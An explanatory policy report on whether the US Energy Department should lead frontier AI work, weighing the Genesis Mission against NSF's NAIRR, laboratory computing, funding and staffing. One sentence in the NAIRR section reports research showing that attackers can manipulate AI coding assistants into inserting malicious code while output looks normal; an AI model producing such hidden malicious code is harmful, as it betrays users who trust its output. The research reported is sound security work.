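# Skeptics of Energy Department leadership in frontier AI: the NAIRR alternative and doubts about the national laboratories' capacity

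## The Energy Department's role in AI and what the skeptics dispute

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) maintains the country's nuclear weapons, cleans up the sites where it once made them, supports new energy technology and pays for a large share of American research in the physical sciences. It does much of this through 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne, which also house some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Since 2023, DOE officials and laboratory scientists have been asking for a leading part in federal work on artificial intelligence. President Trump gave them one in November 2025 with the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI.

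Skeptics dispute whether DOE should also lead in frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of training them. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do that work. Some analysts would rather build up the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program led by the National Science Foundation (NSF) that gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models. Some would leave the frontier to the companies. Others doubt that DOE can pay, hire, buy and build quickly enough. Very few skeptics want DOE out of AI altogether, and much of the disagreement arises because people use "leadership in AI" to mean quite different jobs.

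### Who runs the laboratories

DOE owns the national laboratories but, with rare exceptions, does not run them. Under a management and operating contract, a company, university or consortium (the operating contractor) manages the site and employs its staff. A computer scientist at Argonne therefore works for the contractor and is not a civil servant. According to the Institute for Progress, a science and innovation policy think tank, the Office of Science oversees ten laboratories, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees three, and four other DOE offices oversee one each.

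The Office of Science, with a budget of around $8 billion a year, funds basic research and operates supercomputers for open science, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge. NNSA, a separately organized agency inside DOE, is responsible for nuclear weapons and for the laboratories that design them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The two jointly led the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which prepared the way for the first American machines able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and they share teams on Genesis. But they build different things under different managers, and it is easy to wrongly hold the record of one against the other. A cost overrun on an NNSA weapons plant is relevant to a supercomputer at Oak Ridge only if the two projects' problems have a common cause.

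### From a pitch to Congress to the Genesis Mission

Taylor (2023), in *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*, described the opening move. Laboratory staff had written a 200-page report on AI for science, energy and security, and DOE staff drew on it in congressional briefings, including one for the whole Senate. They proposed six lines of work:

- foundation models for science, meaning large models that users can adapt to many tasks
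- surrogate models, which are fast AI substitutes for slow simulations
- tools that infer the properties of materials or search for materials with given properties
- the design and control of complex engineered systems
- automated experiments
- software engineering

Rick Stevens, who headed computing at Argonne and helped organize the report, told a DOE advisory committee that "only DOE and NNSA" could do this kind of AI research with a strong focus on science, energy and national security. He expected an effort several times the size of the Exascale Computing Project. But he said DOE was probably the wrong organization to lead on monitoring and regulating AI, so even he was not asking for it to lead on AI in general.

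In 2024 the Biden administration turned the idea into a proposal called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Much of FASST concerned scientific tools. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics*, for example, cites DOE's plan to build foundation models for materials science under it. FASST never got beyond planning, according to the Institute for Progress, but some of the work continued. Zhang (2025) points out in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that some of the first $320 million in Genesis awards, which DOE announced in December 2025, came from competitions that had opened in 2024.

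Genesis began with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), in the Federal Register, in which President Trump compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He made the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out within DOE and gave general leadership, including coordination with other agencies, to the White House science adviser. The Secretary had to set up a shared system, the American Science and Security Platform, with supercomputers and secure cloud computing, AI agents, simulation and prediction tools, models for particular scientific fields, datasets, and equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national problems for the platform to work on, and 270 days to try to show it working on at least one.

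DOE published 26 such problems, which it calls challenges, in February 2026. FedScoop reported that other parts of the government, including the Department of Defense, NASA and NSF, joined the Genesis Mission in July. By November, around 15 agencies were involved, along with a consortium of about 70 organizations (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). NSF, the agency behind NAIRR, now takes part in both Genesis and NAIRR, which makes them harder to see as straightforward rivals.

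### Training frontier AI, hosting it, and using AI for science

Training frontier AI means building a new general-purpose model, which takes very large clusters of chips, specialist engineers and substantial spending. Secure hosting is a smaller undertaking, in which a laboratory runs a company's existing model inside a government facility so that staff can use it on sensitive problems. Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. Los Alamos uses its own supercomputer, Venado, and its own security to run OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research.

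AI for science is the use of AI models, often small and specialized, to speed up research. One example is Sandia's MALA software, which the Department of Energy features among its Genesis projects. Unlike a chatbot, MALA is built for a narrow task. It combines machine learning with physics calculations to predict how electrons behave in a material. The standard method, density functional theory, requires so much computing that practical simulations are limited to a few hundred atoms. MALA is more than 5,000 times faster for systems of 2,000 atoms, and researchers have used it on more than 100,000 atoms.

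An institution could be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, so it matters which one Genesis involves. DOE's documents suggest it is AI for science. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced new partner commitments to what it called "the national AI-for-science effort". The executive order defines the mission as speeding up the use of AI in scientific discovery, and the models it lists for the platform are "domain-specific".

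The 26 challenges fit this description too. The Institute for Progress sorts them into eight on basic science, seven on cutting costs, six on national security, three on manufacturing, one on data center technology and one on digitizing old nuclear records. None involves building a general-purpose model to compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Where DOE plans to train a foundation model, the purpose is narrow. For example, its *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes a plan to train one for nuclear cleanup on more than 30 years of operating data from waste-processing plants, so that engineers can predict how a process that works in the laboratory will behave at full scale.

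The projects that DOE has chosen look much the same. Its October 2026 announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, brought the first-year total to 297. The twelve larger awards in that round include work on RNA structures, geothermal reservoirs, enzymes and microchips for extreme environments. Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects and national laboratories lead 87, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*.

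Some evidence does suggest a role in frontier AI. The order opens with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for computers that can handle large-scale model training. One early award gave Argonne $30 million for a consortium to build self-improving models across several scientific and engineering fields, which is probably the closest Genesis comes to frontier work, though it is still aimed at science. According to Zhang's account of a House Science Committee hearing, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs Genesis, told the committee that he wanted to take AI beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering. The Institute for Progress also calls Genesis "more than an AI-for-science initiative", because several challenges would use AI for permits, paperwork and running facilities. Those uses broaden DOE's work with AI without moving the department into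 training frontier models. Genesis gets those models from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed agreements with DOE, and industry partners have promised computing power and access to models.

The phrase "Super Intelligence" now appears throughout the Department of Energy's Genesis pages, but the department's aims have not changed. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". A September version of the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) opened with a promise to "harness AI" for breakthroughs in energy, science and security. The current version has the same sentence with "Super Intelligence (SI)" in place of "AI".

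### The case for the department

Proponents point to a combination of resources at DOE that few universities or companies can offer. The department has decades of experience in buying and running supercomputers and in sharing them among outside scientists. Its laboratories hold scientific data that nobody could scrape from the internet, and they operate the particle accelerators, light sources and test reactors that can produce more. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, started the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank, on which Google DeepMind later trained AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning model for predicting protein shapes. The NNSA laboratories also do classified work every day and have the closed networks and cleared staff it requires.

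The case for Energy Department (DOE) leadership is strongest in AI for science, where data and instruments are often the scarce ingredients. The Federation of American Scientists memo makes the most concrete version of the argument, focusing on the search for new materials, which researchers still conduct largely by hand. It proposes that DOE assemble physics and chemistry datasets (about $100 million), train models on them ($10–100 million, depending on how much private partners do), and build one or two robotic laboratories to test the models' suggestions around the clock ($20–40 million). The test results would then be used to improve the models. The memo argues that government should lead because much of materials research is too far from a product to attract private investment, and that DOE is the best-placed department to do it.

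The same memo warns that DOE's data, one of its supposed strengths, is held in outdated systems split among facilities, and that the department's rules on access and retention make it difficult or impossible to combine datasets. Gil made a similar point in November 2026, when he told Wilkinson that making existing datasets ready for AI would still take a huge amount of effort. DOE does have a data advantage, but it has yet to realize a fair part of it.

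The laboratories' experience with classified work is a stronger argument for secure hosting than for any other role in AI. In an analysis for CSIS, Wentz sees both benefits and risks in such hosting. If companies' models run on machines designed for national security work, laboratories can use them in systems that detect cyberattacks or in simulations that expose faults in the nuclear stockpile. But every company, university and cloud service that joins a shared data system gives attackers another way in. As the laboratories harden their own networks, attackers have more reason to target a partner with weaker security. Wentz cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data.

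Wentz's more unusual argument is that a shared system's closeness to nuclear weapons work would deter some attackers. If a foreign service broke in only to steal a company's model, the American government might mistake the theft for reconnaissance of the arsenal and respond far more harshly than it would to ordinary commercial espionage. Some attackers would stay away for fear of that response, but if one did not, the mistake could escalate a theft into a crisis. The reasoning is plausible, though Wentz offers no case of a breach in a laboratory partnership to test it against. He would still allow the partnerships, with strict vetting before anyone gets access to shared data and the most sensitive material confined to the laboratories. He also wants the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure.

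### What the skeptics doubt

Two of the organizations whose criticisms come up most readily in this debate support DOE. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that DOE lead AI for materials science. The Institute for Progress supports Genesis on the condition that DOE choose fewer priorities and set results that Congress can measure, and that Congress then provide the extra money. Their criticisms matter because both organizations want the program to work, but neither should be listed as an opponent.

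Some skeptics argue that a department organized around energy, physical science and nuclear weapons will tend to pick problems and partners to match, which is one reason to prefer NAIRR for researchers and teachers in other fields. A related worry is that Genesis will crowd out the rest of DOE's science. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The Institute for Progress complains that Genesis has too many purposes. It has 26 goals, compared with the Manhattan Project's one, plus a platform for general scientific use. The goals and the platform have different needs. The cleanup challenge needs data from Savannah River and a supercomputer at Argonne, while a general platform needs data, computing and robotic laboratories across the whole system to work together. The institute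 wants DOE to decide whether the goals or the platform come first, though it admits that any choice will upset the laboratories that lose by it and their representatives in Congress. This is a serious criticism of how DOE runs AI for science, but it has little bearing on who should train frontier models.

Training frontier AI models takes computing power and people, and DOE has to compete for both with companies that can spend and pay far more. The Institute for Progress comes closest to outright skepticism on this point. It suggests that DOE may do better as a coordinator that takes on early risks than "as a standalone leader", because industry spends far more on computing than the federal government can offer.

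Skeptics also doubt that DOE can deliver projects on time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has long criticized DOE's management of contracts and large projects, particularly in weapons and cleanup work. Someone persuaded by those audits could still think DOE is the natural home for AI in fusion or materials research, where delays matter less. But frontier AI companies replace their best models within months, so a data center that opens two years late may no longer serve its purpose.

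## The case for the National Science Foundation's shared research resource

NAIRR, the NSF-led program for sharing AI resources, lets researchers and teachers propose their own projects within broad focus areas, whereas Genesis starts from DOE's list of challenges. People who prefer NAIRR mostly want more researchers to be able to work on AI and choose what they study.

### How a project gets computing time

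Most researchers at American universities, nonprofits and government laboratories can apply to the NAIRR pilot, as can startups and small businesses that hold federal grants. Applicants do not have to be citizens, but the work must involve AI and take place in the United States. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes the process. Applicants write up to three pages on the project's goal, the computing it needs and the team's readiness to start. At least two reviewers judge each proposal, in roughly monthly rounds. A committee with a member from every organization that supplies resources then matches successful proposals to machines, and may change the amount requested. Applicants hear back within three months. Those who succeed have a year to use the resources and must share their results openly.

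Reviewers expect applicants to show how they calculated the computing time they request. One sample request that Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent asks for 50,000 hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work, and 25,000 hours on another kind of AI chip, for 200 training runs. About 70 GPUs running for a month would supply the GPU hours.

Successful applicants receive hours on a computer, cloud credits or access to a model, but no money. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* page says applicants should already have funding for their research. An award is therefore of little use to a group that cannot pay its graduate students.

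The resources come from NSF, 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations. NSF lists what each has pledged, including:

- $30 million of support from Nvidia, most of it time on the company's own cloud
- $20 million in credits on Microsoft's cloud
- up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and effects on society
- one million GPU hours from Voltage Park, a cloud company
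- online programming notebooks for 20,000 students from Vocareum, an education company
- datasets from NASA, the Department of Agriculture and others
- time on DOE's Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge

KnotGym, a project at Cornell University, is an example of what researchers do with a small award. The Cornell team had a start-up allocation, which gives up to three months on a single resource and is decided within two weeks. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, the team built a virtual environment in which an AI system looks at images of a rope and tries to tie, untie or rearrange it. *Knot So Simple* (2025), the team's paper, explains that the simulator treats each rope as a chain of beads and that the knots have up to four crossings. A system earns five points for matching the target's pattern of crossings and loses five if it runs out of its 50 steps.

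The researchers used NAIRR computers to train and compare several kinds of AI on these tasks. The systems untied simple knots well but did worse as the knots grew more complex, a finding useful for robotics. The team presented the work at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Research like this needs a fair amount of computing, but far less than a frontier company's cluster provides.

Some awards are larger. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to train AI on how antibodies and other proteins interact.

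### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million center

Congress asked for a plan in 2020, and a task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organizations delivered it in January 2023. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, with a new $750 million investment every two years to keep the equipment current. An independent organization would run the system day to day for $55–65 million a year.

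A majority of the task force wanted NSF to be the administrative home because it already worked with researchers in every field of science and had long paid for shared computing. But the members gave strategic direction to a committee of several agencies, because they thought a single agency in full control would probably narrow NAIRR to its own mission and neglect researchers whom other agencies support. This worry applies more strongly to DOE, whose mission is narrower than NSF's.

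NSF began on a much smaller scale. An executive order in October 2023 gave it 90 days to launch a pilot, which it did in January 2024 using existing agency budgets and donations. DOE and NSF announced the first 35 projects that May. OpenMined's *One Year In*, an account by one of the pilot's private partners, reported more than 250 projects in 40 states after a year. NSF counted more than 600 projects and 6,000 students by the second anniversary, and in September 2026 it reported more than 800 projects.

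That is rapid growth, though a count of projects is a weak measure of success. When a congressman asked in 2024 how NSF would evaluate the pilot, NSF's Tess deBlanc-Knowles named two indicators: the number of underserved researchers it reached and the variety of projects they completed. The published totals do not separate underserved researchers from the rest.

On September 1, 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. In 2025, Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* described the award as $35 million annually, but NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research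 Resource* (2025), sets $35 million as the ceiling for the whole award.

The center will build a single web portal, coordinate the donors and help users. Under NSF's terms, it cannot spend the money on research, or on buying or running the computers that researchers use. Its funding is therefore fairly compared with the task force's $55–65 million a year for operations, not with its $2.6 billion, and is little more than a tenth of the operations figure.

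NAIRR also lacked a firm legal basis when NSF called for proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in March 2025 to write it into law. Their version would also let NAIRR accept donations from companies and federal agencies, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*. Tech Brew reported in September 2025 that the bill had not passed, despite bipartisan support. President Trump's AI Action Plan also backs NAIRR but does not guarantee its funding. NSF can renew the operations center for another five years only if money is available and priorities have not changed.

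### Access, open questions and a few large firms

The task force found that computing power and data for AI had become concentrated in large companies, well-resourced universities and national laboratories. Giving DOE the lead would put one of those three groups in charge of federal AI research, although DOE does share its machines with outside scientists. Even rich universities are short of AI resources. McKenzie (2024), in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*, reports testimony from Chaouki Abdallah of Georgia Tech, which was then spending around $200 million a year on AI-related research. One researcher at an AI institute there switched to a more advanced version of ChatGPT and used up the institute's $1,000 monthly budget for it in a day. A dean from Oakland University in Michigan told the same hearing that smaller research universities were worse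 off.

Advocates also expect wider access to change which questions researchers ask. Companies have little commercial reason to fund work that leads to no product or that exposes faults in products they already sell. The task force named auditing, testing and AI safety among the fields that would benefit. In *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, Cary had urged the task force to support research regardless of commercial value, including work on safety and security.

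NAIRR has funded work of this kind. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette showed that an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while the assistants' output still looked normal. A group at Northeastern University is using NAIRR computers for a service that will let outside researchers study what happens inside large language models.

At the 2024 hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee and a sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, said that AI "should not be owned by the biggest companies in the world" and that startups and researchers should also have access to it.

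NAIRR's dependence on those same companies weakens this argument. Nvidia and Microsoft alone pledged $50 million to the pilot, more than the operations center will receive over five years. Companies can also stop giving, and by September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop were listing the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause".

Donors also sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants can ask to keep a proposal hidden from private donors, but only if they request only government-funded resources. A researcher who wants to audit a company's model with that company's credits therefore cannot make that request. The AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021) had already argued that the plan would fall short of democratizing the field.

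Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that programs like NAIRR need safeguards against political interference as well as corporate influence. Her concern has some basis. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reports that NSF began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, including some for detecting deepfakes, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity.

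NAIRR's own priorities have also shifted. In 2024 the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page listed AI safety, cancer treatment and climate among the focus areas. Michael and Middelkoop's 2025 list includes "interpretability, security and trust" but omits cancer and climate, although reviewers may still consider other projects as a second priority. Safety research therefore still fits the list, but applicants' freedom to choose their questions depends partly on who is president.

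### What NAIRR can and cannot replace

NAIRR is no substitute for an organization that trains frontier AI. In 2024, CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated that the pilot's machines together had the computing power of about 5,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Meta was planning to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

The NAIRR machines also had other users, so CSET counted only the hours set aside for AI projects. It calculated that the pilot could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 once, if every project had given up its share, but could not have trained GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the year before. Frontier models have advanced considerably since then.

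DOE's Summit made up about 87.5 percent of that capacity, and DOE was due to retire it in October 2024. Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 list of resources does not include Summit. By then, NSF-supported centers had added newer machines with a total of 1,360 H100-class chips, plenty for hundreds of projects like KnotGym but too few for frontier training.

The task force wanted NAIRR to serve both researchers who train large models and many smaller users. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the 2024 hearing that NAIRR should reserve part of its resources for a few very large projects each year, and an Oak Ridge official agreed. That would help university teams that need more than a normal allocation, but it would leave less for everyone else. Even all of NAIRR's resources would be small next to a frontier company's.

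NAIRR could replace DOE leadership only if the main aim is wide access. It serves that aim better than Genesis because a linguist or an economist can apply with an idea about AI that has nothing to do with energy or national security. It offers nothing to someone who wants the government to train its own frontier model, and it lacks particle accelerators and classified networks, which are two of the main reasons for giving DOE a role.

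### Whether computing power is what researchers lack

The case for NAIRR assumes that a shortage of computing holds researchers back. CSET tested this with a survey, published in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. CSET drew up a list of about 31,000 American AI researchers, most of whom had published in leading journals or at leading conferences, and received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones.

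Of the researchers surveyed, 90 percent said that specialized knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of computing. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy computing. Academics used about as many GPU hours as researchers in industry, although the academics may have used cheaper chips.

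But about 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project for lack of computing, and the heaviest users worried most about having enough in future. Gelles and colleagues concluded that free computing from NAIRR could widen the gap between the heaviest users and everyone else if the heaviest users are also the keenest to get more.

Most of the survey responses date from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Micah Musser, the report's lead author, still described large language models in an opinion article as "important but anomalous". These models have since become central to AI research, so the share of researchers who need a lot of computing has probably risen.

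In 2023, CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* also said that growth in the computing needs of the largest models was slowing. Meta's plans for 350,000 chips the following year suggest that companies disagreed. Demand for NAIRR is further evidence against a slowdown. OpenMined reported that researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU hours in the pilot's first year. But researchers had little reason to limit their requests for free computing, and the figure does not show how many would have preferred a grant.

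When Gelles and colleagues asked in 2022 what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose computing. This preference for staff and flexible money is awkward for the NAIRR, which provides computer time but not salaries, and for DOE, since supercomputers are a large part of what the department offers.

### Shared machines and a threatened budget

In practice NAIRR has never been independent of DOE. The department kept Summit running for several extra months, without additional funding, so that the NAIRR pilot could use it. Eight of the pilot's first 35 projects ran on DOE systems, according to NCSA, the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois. DOE also leads NAIRR Secure, the branch for research on sensitive data, with the National Institutes of Health. DOE's laboratories use NAIRR as well; Pei Zhang at Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an allocation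 to train a foundation model of turbulence.

The two agencies have moved closer together since NSF joined Genesis. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the new operations center, says the center's work aligns with Genesis by giving the wider research community access to computing, data and training.

Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff at the White House science office under President Biden, has argued that DOE and NSF funding do different jobs and that neither can replace the other (Liu, 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). He welcomed the Genesis money and said of the two agencies, "It's not a competition." NSF paid for decades of the research behind today's AI, and Ramzanali thinks future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI specialists.

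He objected to the budget around it. Congress gave NSF about $8.8 billion a year for 2025 and 2026, but the president requested $4.0 billion for 2027, about 55 percent less. Congress will decide the final amount. A cut that large would hurt NAIRR even if the operations center kept its full award, because many researchers who use NAIRR's computers rely on NSF grants to pay their teams. A researcher at the University of North Carolina told Liu that his computer science department had already limited its recruitment of graduate research scholars to three because it lacked funding.

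## Whether the laboratories can match industry's computing power and pay

NAIRR's machines are too small to train frontier AI. DOE has larger ones, but people who would leave the frontier to private companies think they are still far too small. They argue that training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a team of specialists, and that companies spend far more than the government on both. In their view, a laboratory that tried to compete would probably end up with a weaker model, after using money and machine time that its scientists needed for other work. They conclude that DOE should buy access to company models, or coordinate research that uses them, and leave the training to industry.

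The conclusion holds only if Congress is unwilling to pay for more chips and the laboratories cannot attract the specialists. The evidence on chips and money is much better than the evidence on specialists.

### A smaller customer with smaller models

Glenn Lockwood gives the most detailed version of the argument in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or...* (2024), his response to DOE's call for public comments on the initiative. Lockwood had left a DOE laboratory and was working on computing infrastructure in the AI industry. He says he left partly because DOE was growing more distant from the rest of the technology business. He has first-hand knowledge of both sides, but he now makes his living in the industry he favors.

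DOE used to influence chip design because it bought some of the world's largest computers. Oak Ridge's Titan was the first supercomputer to use GPUs at scale, in 2012, and the Institute for Progress says DOE's early work with Nvidia launched the kind of computing that AI now depends on. Lockwood thinks DOE has lost this influence. Nvidia had disclosed that four customers supplied almost half of its revenue in one quarter, and they were buying more than DOE's computing programs could afford. He also points to Summit, which in 2018 became the first DOE flagship machine with Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI. DOE's press release for the launch did not mention them, and Lockwood infers that Summit had no influence on their development. The sales figures support his view much better than the press release, which is weak evidence of who influenced the chips'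 design.

If DOE can no longer steer the market, Lockwood says, it should adapt to what the market sells. Scientists usually ask for 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits of each number, while AI companies want chips that handle shorter numbers much faster. He thinks DOE should first ask how much science it can do with shorter numbers. Where science does need something different, he suggests that DOE work with other buyers, including programs such as NAIRR.

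Lockwood's second criticism is that DOE is unclear about what it means by a foundation model. DOE experts had given talks about "trillion-parameter" models for science (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training). But the successful examples they cited had only a few billion parameters, and DOE could train those in a couple of hours. He asks DOE to say which kind it wants, because success with small models is not evidence that it could build the large ones.

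Lockwood then estimates how long DOE would need to train a large model. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 54 days to train on a cluster roughly as powerful as Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. He estimates that Frontier would have needed three to six months with no other users, and at least twice as long for a model with a trillion parameters. DOE has since bought newer chips, so it could probably train a model like Llama 3.1 faster today. But Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024, and a model that only matched it now would be far behind the leading ones.

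The Institute for Progress seems to reach a similar conclusion about computing, since it advises DOE to coordinate and take on early risks. It puts industry's investment in new data centers at over $100 billion. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Washington AI conference that AI was "mostly going to be driven by private capital and private businesses", with the laboratories as partners, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Wright's department runs Genesis, so his statement is strong evidence that DOE is not trying to replace the companies.

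None of this is an argument against DOE's work on AI for science. The Institute for Progress says that ordinary chatbot models will not be enough for many of the Genesis challenges and that specialized models will have to be built. It wants DOE to build a new model only where that adds something, for example by publishing a model that a company would keep private. Lockwood calls scientific data DOE's strongest asset for small models. He suggests distillation, in which researchers use a company's frontier model to generate training data and then train a small, efficient model on a laboratory machine. DOE would need access to a frontier model for this, but would not have to train one.

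### Chips in use and chips on order

DOE's newest AI machines are small by industry's standards, and the largest of them is still only a plan.

The Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge is running. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, described it in November as the first Genesis supercomputer to go live. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between DOE and the chipmaker AMD, according to Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates Lux, says the machine has more than 4,000 GPUs. Lux entered the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, in 14th place. That ranking uses 64-bit arithmetic, and few companies enter their AI clusters, so Lux's rank is weak evidence of how DOE compares with industry.

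Argonne is due to get two Nvidia systems, Equinox and Solstice. It planned to start building Equinox, with 10,000 GPUs, as soon as it announced the project, and expected delivery in 2026. Equinox had presumably not opened by late November, since Amir called Lux the first Genesis machine to go live. Solstice would have 100,000 GPUs, more than any other AI machine at the laboratories, and use 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. Lockwood notes that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be built.

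For comparison, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that xAI's Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data center, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September. Solstice works out to about two kilowatts per chip, and applying that ratio to the two smaller DOE machines gives a rough estimate of their power use.

| System | GPUs | Power (megawatts) | Status in late November 2026 |
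|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | more than 4,000 | about 8 (estimate) | running |
| Equinox | 10,000 | about 20 (estimate) | due in 2026 |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 200 | announced |
| Colossus 2 | – | 946 | running |

On these figures, Lux has less than 1 percent of the power of Colossus 2. If all three DOE machines were finished now, together they would have about a quarter of it, and Colossus 2 is only one company's site. DOE also has to divide its machines among hundreds of scientific projects, while a company can devote most of a cluster to a single model for months.

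### Where the Genesis money came from

More money could narrow the gap in chips, but much of the funding that officials announce for Genesis already belonged to existing research programs.

The $320 million that DOE announced in December 2025 included $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will connect the laboratories' data, models and computers. Another $79 million was for SciDAC, a long-running program that pairs scientists with computing experts, and $16 million was for DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego, according to Lockwood's notes on Genesis. In March 2026, DOE invited applications for another $293 million. According to slides from the DOE Office of Science, a small team could receive $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test whether AI improved its research, and a larger team could receive $6 million to $15 million over three years. These sums are useful for a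 research group but are not meant to pay for training a frontier model.

Lockwood accuses DOE of relabelling money it already had, and he is largely right. The Institute for Progress traces most of the funding in both rounds to the Office of Science's ordinary budget and to money that laboratories set aside for research of their own choosing. But some was new money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025, which gave DOE $150 million for civilian AI for science and another $115 million for NNSA.

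Lockwood's more serious charge is that, as he understands it, DOE took the $293 million from the research budgets of its program offices, which now have to compete to win it back. He offers no budget documents to support this. Gil denied in his November 2026 interview with Zhang that his office was diverting research funds.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Other research loses no funding if an office uses Genesis money for a fusion project it would have supported anyway, but it does if the project replaces one that had no use for AI, even though the money stays within the office. Settling the matter would require comparing each office's grants before and after Genesis began.

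In July 2026 the administration announced a much bigger figure, more than $5 billion, but this covers commitments by more than 15 agencies, not just DOE (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The agencies will contribute research awards, funding competitions, datasets and the use of their facilities. The announcement does not break the total down by agency or separate new money from old. That same week the White House science adviser said that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).

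DOE's best chance of substantial new funding was the president's request for $1.2 billion in 2027 for an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected it, according to Wilkinson. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed capping Genesis-related work in three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, a little under 40 percent of the request. Congress had not passed a final bill by November 23, and a temporary measure was keeping DOE at its 2026 funding levels until December 11.

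Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission's impact, and that it could not reach its full scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. Even the full $1.2 billion would have been about 1 percent of the $100 billion the Institute for Progress cites for industry's data centers. The argument for private leadership is therefore strong on computing. To change that, Congress would have to increase DOE's AI budget many times over, and it has just turned down a far smaller increase.

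### Whether specialists stay

It is harder to tell whether DOE could assemble the staff. The most thorough evidence comes from GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), an audit of the contractors that run nuclear weapons sites. GAO collected staffing records from six contractors at seven sites, mostly for 2018 to 2022, and interviewed contractors and NNSA officials. The contractors employ about 55,000 people, including the staff of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia.

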